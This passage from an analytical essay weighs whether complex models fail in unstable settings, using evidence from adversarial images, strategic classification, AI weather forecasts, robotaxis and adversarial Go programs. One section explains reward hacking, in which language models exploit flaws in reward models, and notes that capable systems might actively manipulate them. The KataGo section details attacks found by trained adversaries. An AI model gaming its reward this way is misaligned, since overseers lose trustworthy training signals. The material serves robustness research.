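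Taori and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Swag, a test of everyday reasoning that researchers had also filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59 percent at publication, compared with 85 percent for a human expert. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86 percent.

ImageNet-A came from a search that filtered images against one model and then stopped. If the researchers had repeated the filtering for every new model, each model would have scored close to zero on the images collected against it. The difference matters because, as Gilmer and colleagues explain, a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them.

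But training on such samples may not help much. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, and it classified less than 2 percent of the rest correctly. Changing the model's design worked better, and the best one tested scored 28 percent. Adversarial training slightly lowered the score, from 2.17 to 1.68 percent. A fixed collection can stay hard for a particular kind of model, but it doesn't get harder as models improve.

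### Influenza and immunity

Influenza repeatedly gets past human immunity, although it has no aims. After an infection or a vaccination, the immune system recognises viruses similar to those it has encountered, much as a classifier recognises inputs similar to its training data. The virus often makes errors when it copies itself, and some errors change the surface proteins that antibodies attach to. Most of the resulting variants spread no better than the original. A variant that antibodies recognise less well can infect people who are immune to its relatives, so it leaves more descendants.

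A modest advantage can be enough. Suppose one virus in a million carries such a change, each infection takes three days to cause the next, and the variant infects 30 percent more people per round than its rivals. It will be as common as they are after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.3) ≈ 53 rounds,

or a little over five months.

This process both responds and searches. If people had been immune to other strains, other variants would have spread. Vaccine makers therefore have to update flu vaccines, just as engineers retrain a spam filter, and a vaccine's success against old strains is weak evidence about new ones. (Google Flu Trends had a different problem, because the virus was not evolving in response to Google's forecasts.)

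### Applicants who adjust to a rule

People who apply for loans or benefits also respond to the models that assess them. Most want to be approved, and those who deserve approval want the model to be right. *Strategic Classification* (2015) treats this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who then changes their features if they would gain more than they lose.

Suppose a lender finds that people with savings of at least $500 usually repay. Applicants can pay to make their savings look larger, and a loan is worth enough to them that they will inflate the amount by up to $50. If the lender sets the cutoff at $500, everyone with at least $450 will qualify. If it sets the cutoff at $550, only people with at least $500 will qualify, so the lender again approves the right applicants. But people with between $500 and $550 must now pay to inflate their savings to get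 a loan they already deserved.

The lender needs to know how much applicants will spend on changing their features. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that used this information. Researchers built an app that imitated digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from how people use their phones. Rules that accounted for the cost of manipulation fitted the original data less closely than standard machine learning but performed substantially better once people could respond to the rules.

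People can respond to a rule without deceiving anyone. The same study cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people gave qualifying for a larger loan as one of their five main reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Saving may make them more likely to repay, in which case the rule has helped make its own prediction true.

#### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) placed strategic classification within a broader theory of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of this theory, gives two examples. If a website predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, they are more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

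The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that effects of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a published forecast can still be right if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a forecast that a share *f* of drivers will take a road leads a share 0.8 − 0.6*f* to take it. If the forecast is 20 percent, 68 percent take the road, and if it is 80 percent, 32 percent do, but a forecast of 50 percent is correct.

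An attacker's reaction to a forecast may not be continuous. Suppose the attacker strikes port A whenever the defender forecasts a less than 50 percent chance of an attack there, and strikes port B otherwise. Then no forecast the defender makes can be correct.

Retraining a model can succeed under a related condition. Suppose engineers repeatedly retrain a model on the data that resulted from using the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably smooth and curved loss functions, the successive models approach a single stable one if

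*εβ*/*γ* < 1.

Here *ε* measures how much the data can shift when the model changes, *β* how sensitive the slope of the loss is to the data, and *γ* how strongly the loss curves as the model's parameters change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this number is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance by at least a factor of about 1,000. Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In the simulated spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, it alternated between two levels of performance.

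A stable model isn't always a good one. The data it helps produce give the engineers no reason to change it, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber. A different model might lead to different data and make fewer errors on them.

### Flaws in a score

The model that errs can also be a scoring rule whose inputs come from a second model trained to score highly. The second model may engage in reward hacking, which means raising its score in a way the designers did not intend. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which a reward model learns to favour length because informative answers tend to be longer. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

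Choosing the highest-scoring answer can exploit a scoring error even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a reward model gives honest answers up to 90 points, but gives 100 to any answer that contains a certain meaningless phrase, which appears in one random answer in 100,000. If a program generates a million random answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will contain the phrase with a probability of 99.995 percent.

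Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people often state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. If quality and error are independent normal variables with mean 0 and the same variance, and their sum is the score, an item that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2.
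- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer indicate the likely damage.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades improves the grades but not the students' knowledge.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

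Only the adversarial variant requires another agent. The other three can mislead someone who sincerely wants the measure and the goal to agree.

The harm from selecting for high scores can depend on rare scoring errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses scores that consist of true quality plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores. A natural long tail of scoring errors may do little harm when nobody selects for high scores, but a search for high scores will find those errors.

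Influenza and reward hacking belong to a third category, search without an opponent, in which selection for a high score or survival finds a model's errors even though nobody wants the model to fail. This requires a supply of variants, a way of keeping the successful ones, and some success that comes from the model's mistakes. Loan applicants can collectively produce something similar if they copy whatever got their neighbours approved. An applicant who knows they can't repay and fakes their savings, however, is an ordinary opponent.

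### Intention or responsive search

The table compares these cases with a flooded road and a spammer.

| Source of inputs | Responds to the model? | Searches? | Does anyone want failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | No | No | No |
| Original Christchurch broadcast | No | No | Probably |
| Deliberately edited copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cones on robotaxis | Yes | Mostly at first | Yes |
| ImageNet-A, for later models | No | No longer | No |
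| Influenza | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loan applicants | Yes | Some do | A few |
| Training against a score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spammer with feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Spammers act with intent and influenza doesn't, but defenders face much the same problem with both. New variants spread because they get past the current defence, and each update to the defence favours different ones. The people who posted the original Christchurch broadcast and the edited copies presumably all wanted the video to stay up, but only the edits changed in response to the detection software. Spammers who added random words without feedback from the filter also wanted it to fail, but in Graham-Cumming's test such messages almost never got through.

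The presence of a search that responds to the model is therefore a better guide than intention to whether a measured error rate will last. The measurement assumes that the mix of inputs doesn't depend on the model's mistakes. If the mix shifts towards those mistakes, the old rate no longer applies, whether a criminal, a virus or a training program caused the shift. The search and the response both matter. ImageNet-A came from a search for errors but is now fixed, so new models can improve on it. Viewers respond to a video recommendation without searching for its errors, and their response can make the prediction more accurate.

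Research on adversarial examples is less consistent about the role of intention. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, yet their argument about what a defender can do depends on whether the attacker's procedure uses the defender's model. Intention also matters less in the mathematics than one might expect. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) names a 2011 study by Brückner and Scheffer, which was motivated by spam filtering, as one of the first to model this kind of game. The same framework can therefore describe both spammers and loan applicants, taking what each person wants as an input.

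The best objection is that intention helps to predict what happens after a search fails. A virus can't plan a series of mutations that are useful only once the last one occurs. But someone who wants to stop a self-driving car can switch from altering stop signs to using a traffic cone. Criminals who couldn't get past strong customer authentication persuaded customers to approve payments themselves. A company that knows people resent its cars can also expect interference before anyone has tried it. It can negotiate with those people or take them to court, neither of which is possible with a virus.

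These are good reasons to find out who wants a model to fail. But intention has these effects mostly by changing the search for failures, since people with a goal can look in more places, plan ahead and start again after a setback. Wanting a model to fail has little effect on its error rate unless someone searches for failures.

The objection becomes stronger as automated searches become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its results to include adversarial effects, because the language models it used in 2022 weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate the reward model. It warned that its results might not hold for systems that were. Such a system could look for flaws as a person does, including flaws that its training had never rewarded. Defenders would have to prepare for it much as they would for an opponent, even if it pursued only a high score.

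## Does the stable-world argument hold for natural long tails?

Gigerenzer's argument implies that complex models will do poorly wherever new cases keep appearing that don't resemble their data. With a natural long tail, premise 2 can be true even though the setting is stable. The same physical laws apply to air in a hurricane and in a breeze, and a driver's duty to stop for a school bus is the same on a street that is new to the car.

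"Stable" can therefore mean that the rules stay the same, or that past data cover what comes next. If only the data are thin, anything that captures the rules will still work, whether it comes from more data, a simulation or a physics textbook. Weather forecasting is a good test, because the physics is fixed and forecasters can check every forecast within days. (Climate change adds some drift, since it makes record heat more frequent.)

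### Cyclones removed from the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed global weather. A model such as FourCastNet contains no equations of physics. Given the state of the atmosphere, it predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how an AI weather model handles a storm stronger than any it has seen. They trained FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, but first removed every sample in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cutoff removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five. For comparison, they trained some models on the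 full data and others on data from which they had removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five versions on each data set, from different random starting values, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The models trained on strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. They did as well as the other models on ordinary weather and weaker storms.

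This strongly supports premise 1, because the atmosphere was the same in every test and only the sample differed. The amount of data can't explain the failure, since the models that lost a random quarter of the data did fine.

A storm seems to resemble the training data if the data include the same mechanism at similar strength, even in another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data, plenty of equally low pressures outside the tropics remained. These didn't help the models, probably because storms there get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of the heat that condensing water releases. But when the researchers removed strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models still forecast that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and many of the predicted pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For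 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on all the data.

The experiment used only one model, which needs fairly little compute, because each version took a week to train. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) challenges this expectation for rain. Its model, StormGen, turns six hours of observed rainfall into a complete storm, and the storms it generated agreed with severe ones withheld from its training. But StormGen's users can specify a storm's intensity, which makes its task easier than forecasting a severe storm without knowing that one is coming.

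### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses real record-breaking weather instead of removing data. The study covers every case in 2020 in which a place on land outside Antarctica broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring places on the same day. The study compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution physical simulation run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

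The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near that record. The results for 2018 were similar. Fischer called them a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

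HRES calculates the motion of the whole atmosphere from physical equations, which takes far more computing than running an AI model. It is not a simple rule, so when it beats an AI model, one complex model has beaten another, and the result is not evidence for using fewer cues.

It is also doubtful that HRES won, because scoring forecasts only on days when records were broken rewards forecasters who predict records too often. Suppose that on ten similar days the temperature reaches 36°C nine times and a record 41°C once. A forecaster who always predicts 36.5°C has the smallest average squared error, 2.25, but is off by 4.5 degrees on the record day. One who always predicts 41°C has an average squared error of 22.5 but no error on the record day.

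Zhang later co-authored a study of this problem, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It found that HRES tended to do best when only the record events of 2022 were scored, while AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. HRES predicted extremes more often, so false alarms dominated its errors, while misses dominated those of the AI models. Neither way of scoring is neutral. Scoring only record events leaves out false alarms, and one of the alternative scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. The original study partly guarded against this problem by also looking only at cases that both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast as records. HRES still did better in those cases.

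*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead corrected each model's systematic errors before comparing them. It found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including for records. So their forecasts contain useful information about extremes, but someone who uses them uncorrected could still underestimate the danger.

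#### Forecasts with probabilities

The AI models in these comparisons give a single forecast, and their training pushes it towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst of them. HRES instead produces one possible outcome without this averaging. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles, which are sets of several dozen possible outcomes that give a probability for each event. It tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

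The table shows their results for record heat. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't. The first and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the middle column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score | Records hotter than every outcome in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
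|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The AI systems were more accurate than the physical ensemble and predicted records at close to the right frequency. They also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although WeatherNext2's improvement three days ahead shrank to 10 percent. But against ERA5, the reconstruction that most AI models train on, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Some of this uncertainty arises because the datasets contain different records. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022, and ECMWF's own analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

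These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A day that breaks London's July record may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on the whole world could have seen similar heat elsewhere. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere from their training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their study doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation.

Current systems still show such a limit on tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI models on 178 cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted the storm's path better than the physical ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score. It still underestimated the strongest winds, and the physical ensemble's forecasts of those winds were closer to ECMWF's analysis. A cyclone's path depends mostly on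 large-scale winds, which aren't rare, while its peak strength is the rare part. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold for separate features of a case, and a model can be reliable about one feature of a rare storm and unreliable about another.

### More varied data, simulation and built-in laws

If the problem is a thin sample, a wider one should help, and research on image classifiers gave early evidence for this. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions, some with artificially altered images and some with unaltered photographs collected differently from the training data. They measured effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the unfamiliar images beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary ones would predict. For example, if models with 80 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs usually reach 68 percent on a new collection, one that reaches 71 percent has an effective robustness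 of three percentage points.

Methods that protected models against noise or adversarial changes mostly did not help with naturally different photographs. Adversarial training did help models give the same answer on neighbouring video frames, and in one collection adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But those built on ResNet-50 averaged 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because they had lost so much general accuracy.

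Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On one new collection, a model trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points and models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below the trend, so training on many images was not enough by itself. Later models gained much more. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images, roughly matched ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and did far better on several of the collections with natural shifts.

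More varied data still won't include a storm that hasn't happened yet. Engineers often give rare examples extra weight in training, but this can't help with a category that has no examples. Sun and colleagues think it is more promising to simulate strong storms with physical models and add them to the training data.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made such storms from real ones. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used gradient descent to find small changes in the initial weather that would alter its course. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the American coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Like the search for an image that fools a classifier, this method may exploit errors in the model instead of finding a storm that the atmosphere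 could produce. Hakim and Agrawal say that their model does not resolve the hurricane's core and that they don't know how much this matters.

Engineers can also build physical laws into a model, but the right law may be hard to identify. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards approximately balances the forces that push it outwards. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The error was about the same whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, although training on them made its forecasts of strength far better. Enforcing this balance might therefore not have corrected the strength forecasts of models that lacked such training.

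*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that how much models mute extremes depends more on training choices, such as which errors are penalized most, than on the type of network. ECMWF's AI model barely muted the Pacific Northwest heatwave, but the models had more trouble with all the cold extremes the paper examined than with the heat.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Gigerenzer's argument favours human judgment as well as simple rules. City driving has a long tail, and robotaxis have now driven enough to be compared with people. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with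 human drivers, 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections.

Waymo produced the earlier studies itself, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026 is an important check. It found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', according to TechSpot. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco, perhaps because the police don't record crashes consistently. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. Companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive, so a similar comparison may be impossible for Waymo's competitors.

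These figures count against the claim that human judgment does better wherever a setting has a long tail. But they don't show that robotaxis handle rare situations better than people do. Most driving is routine, and people often crash in familiar situations because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A robotaxi could have a far lower crash rate just by avoiding those crashes, even if it handled a strange roadworks layout worse than a person would. The comparison also leaves out harm without a collision, such as a stalled car that delays an ambulance.

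Waymo's mileage is still too small to measure how often the rarest failures occur. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the rule of three, a kind of failure that had never occurred in those miles could still occur as often as 1.1 times per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate at which people die on American roads.

### Gigerenzer on cars and language models

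Gigerenzer proposes adapting roads to self-driving cars, which would shorten the tail. In the earlier example of thirty yes-or-no features, a dedicated lane that fixes ten of them (no cyclists, no parked cars, no oncoming traffic) would cut the possible street scenes from about a billion to about a million. Waymo does something similar on a smaller scale when it keeps its cars away from roads that may flood.

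The proposal is consistent with Gigerenzer's principle, but it implies that a complex model can drive once someone has made the setting predictable enough. It also shifts part of the burden to people outside the cars, who have to behave more predictably or keep out. In his book, Gigerenzer criticises "technological solutionism", the belief that an algorithm can fix every social problem, and warns that it leads to governments and companies tracking people's movements.

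He has also applied the principle to language models. The notes for an interview on El Podcast list his view that these models rely on correlations, not understanding, and cite chess and translation as areas where AI works.

Translation is less obviously stable than chess, because it has no complete set of rules, usage changes, and most long sentences are new. A 20-word sentence with only ten plausible choices for each word has 10²⁰ versions. If translation is still stable, stability must mean that what makes an answer right stays much the same from case to case, even when new cases don't look like old ones. By that standard the atmosphere is also stable, and the principle would predict that complex models succeed on rare weather, where their results have been mixed. Without a test of stability that doesn't depend on how well AI performs, "stable" could become a label for the areas where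 AI has already succeeded.

One could argue that broad training has overtaken the principle, because few cases are truly new to a model trained on enough varied material. This is an objection to premise 2 for a particular model, and CLIP's results are some evidence for it. A stronger objection is that models learn relationships that hold outside their data. Chalumeau and colleagues think their results suggest this for weather "well beyond typical weather conditions". The cyclone experiment supports both sides, because FourCastNet applied what it had learned from one ocean to another but couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to a Category 5. "Correlations" may therefore be a fair description of how such a model learns, but it doesn't tell us how far its knowledge will extend.

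### Simple rules on rare cases

Premise 3 is that a flexible model loses more by fitting accidents of its data than a simple rule loses by ignoring information. The weather evidence suggests a different cause of failure. If FourCastNet had fitted accidents, we would expect different versions to err in different directions, but all five made the strongest storms too weak. The versions used the same data, so comparing them doesn't fully measure variance. But Zhang and colleagues also found mostly one-sided errors in three separately designed models, which underestimated how hot the hot records were and how cold the cold ones were. In terms of the earlier formula, most of the loss comes from bias, and simplifying a model usually increases bias.

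A simple rule learned from the same data would also lack examples of those storms. A rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today misses the first day of record heat, and one that predicts the seasonal average misses every record. Last week's flu figure helped predict this week's, but rare events often come without such a sign.

The closest thing to a contest between a simple rule and a complex learned model on rare weather is the statistical correction in Wessel and colleagues' study. If *m* is the average of the physical ensemble's temperatures and *s*² is their variance, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with

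mean = *a* + *bm* + a seasonal term, and variance = *γ* + *δs*².

The seasonal term has two coefficients, so the whole correction has six. It helped a great deal, and the corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI systems did. But this was partly because it forecast about 1.4 records for every one that happened, and its Brier score was clearly worse than those of both AI systems. In Africa, the corrected ensemble was barely better than the uncorrected one.

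Even this correction was not purely a simple rule, because it depends on 50 runs of a physical model and about 21 million coefficients, which the researchers fitted separately for 351,848 places on land and ten lead times. A simple rule therefore improved a complex model's forecasts of rare heat, but it could not have worked without a complex model, and in this comparison it did not beat the best learned models.

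The case for simple rules is stronger when they contain knowledge that the data lack. The legislators who wrote the school bus law, for example, knew why children cross in front of a stopped bus, so the law also covers streets and weather that no data set includes, as long as the car recognises the bus. HRES has a similar advantage because its physical equations cover storms that nobody has observed. HRES needs a supercomputer, so simplicity can't explain the advantage it shares with a one-sentence law on rare cases.

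"Slow down or stop if something looks odd" may be the most useful simple rule for driving. Stopping is acceptable in most strange situations, so nobody has to foresee the particular one. But the car has to detect that something is odd, and FourCastNet gave no warning that anything was odd about Hurricane Lee. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physical and AI models side by side, and a large disagreement between the models could serve as a warning.

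Caution also does harm when warnings are unreliable. Suppose 1 street scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar in a way that matters, and a detector flags 90 percent of those scenes along with 1 in 1,000 ordinary ones. If the car stops at every flag, it will stop about 11 times in 10,000 scenes, and about 10 of those stops will be unnecessary. An unnecessary stop does little harm on an empty street but a great deal if the car is blocking a fire engine.

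## Does the stable-world argument hold against opponents?

A detector of unusual scenes can help a robotaxi because nobody designs floods to fool it. Opponents, however, can search for inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence. The clearest demonstrations come from Go, one of Gigerenzer's standard examples of a stable world.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program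 considers before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. An adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that Go programs use. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, although its training used only 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

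They trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and it exploited a different weakness. This "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

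The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so a single rating of playing strength can't rank all four consistently.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone.

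Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Those players all tried to beat the program by playing well, and nobody had searched systematically for bad strategies that it couldn't handle.

### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's team changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after further training against repaired versions, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

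*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, in later versions that had received more than twice as much of this training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers tried this because KataGo's network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

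New adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
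| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. The program that went through nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had seen. Training against the attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing needed to find them. But a defender has to find an attack before training against it, so an opponent needs only one attack that the defender hasn't found.

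Only the gift attack was a new kind of attack, and the others were variants of the cyclic attack. In the gift attack, the program gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suspects that it isn't meaningful to focus much on which variant a particular adversary finds. People find the variants about equally easy to counter, but training the programs against one variant didn't reliably help them against the next. It was unclear whether many of the robotaxis' failures at roadworks had one cause or several. The Go results suggest that even when people can see one cause, a network may need a separate correction for each form that cause takes.

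Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more optimistic result in *ResTNet*, where they mixed the two types of network. The existing cyclic adversary, playing from 24 set openings 30 times each, won 70.44 percent of games against an ordinary network and 23.91 percent against the mixed one. However, they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, so the result shows only resistance to an old attack, which KataGo's first repair had also achieved.

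People have recently done better against KataGo without such tricks. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, studied how it plays for months and beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He won the last game by concentrating on territory. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying before the match that an even game against AI was currently impossible to win. Shin therefore needed a two-stone head start, whereas Pelrine had been able to give an earlier version of KataGo nine stones. Shin's victory is little evidence of whether the cyclic attack still works, and the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024.

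### Are fixed rules enough for stability?

Gigerenzer describes a stable world as one with known pay-offs and stable, transparent rules. In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he describes stable situations as those where tomorrow is likely to be the same as today. Go always fits the first description, but it fits the second only while opponents keep playing as they did before.

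Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can train on more than a tiny part of them. When KataGo plays itself, its training games mostly contain positions that arise between two strong players who play alike. An adversary can steer the game into other kinds of positions without breaking any rule. The mix of positions therefore depends on who is playing, even though the rules of Go are very stable.

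Gigerenzer partly anticipates this by recommending that a model be tested on a new population, not just on new samples from the old one. KataGo would have passed many such tests, because it beats professionals and other Go programs that had no part in its training. The opponents that exposed its weakness didn't exist until someone trained them against KataGo. A test population chosen before anyone has studied the model can therefore miss weaknesses that an opponent will find.

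Fixed rules still matter, because they make a permanent repair possible. Perfect play exists in Go, and no opponent can exploit it. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on such a strategy, although real training evidently stops well short of it. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. A bank can't fully defend itself this way, because criminals who can't beat its fraud model can switch to a kind of fraud the model doesn't cover. Fixed rules limit where an opponent can search for weaknesses, but in Go the remaining space is far too large to check.

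### Simple rules that an opponent can study

Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, argue that uncertainty requires simple rules that are robust rather than optimal. No known simple rule plays Go well, so replacing KataGo with one would be a mistake. But a simple rule did stop KataGo from passing too early, and it fixed that problem much better than any retraining fixed the cyclic attack. The rule removed a whole class of errors without weakening KataGo's play much. This was possible because someone could state exactly which passes were dangerous, and nobody has written an equally exact rule for the rings in the cyclic attack.

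#### Cues that are costly to fake

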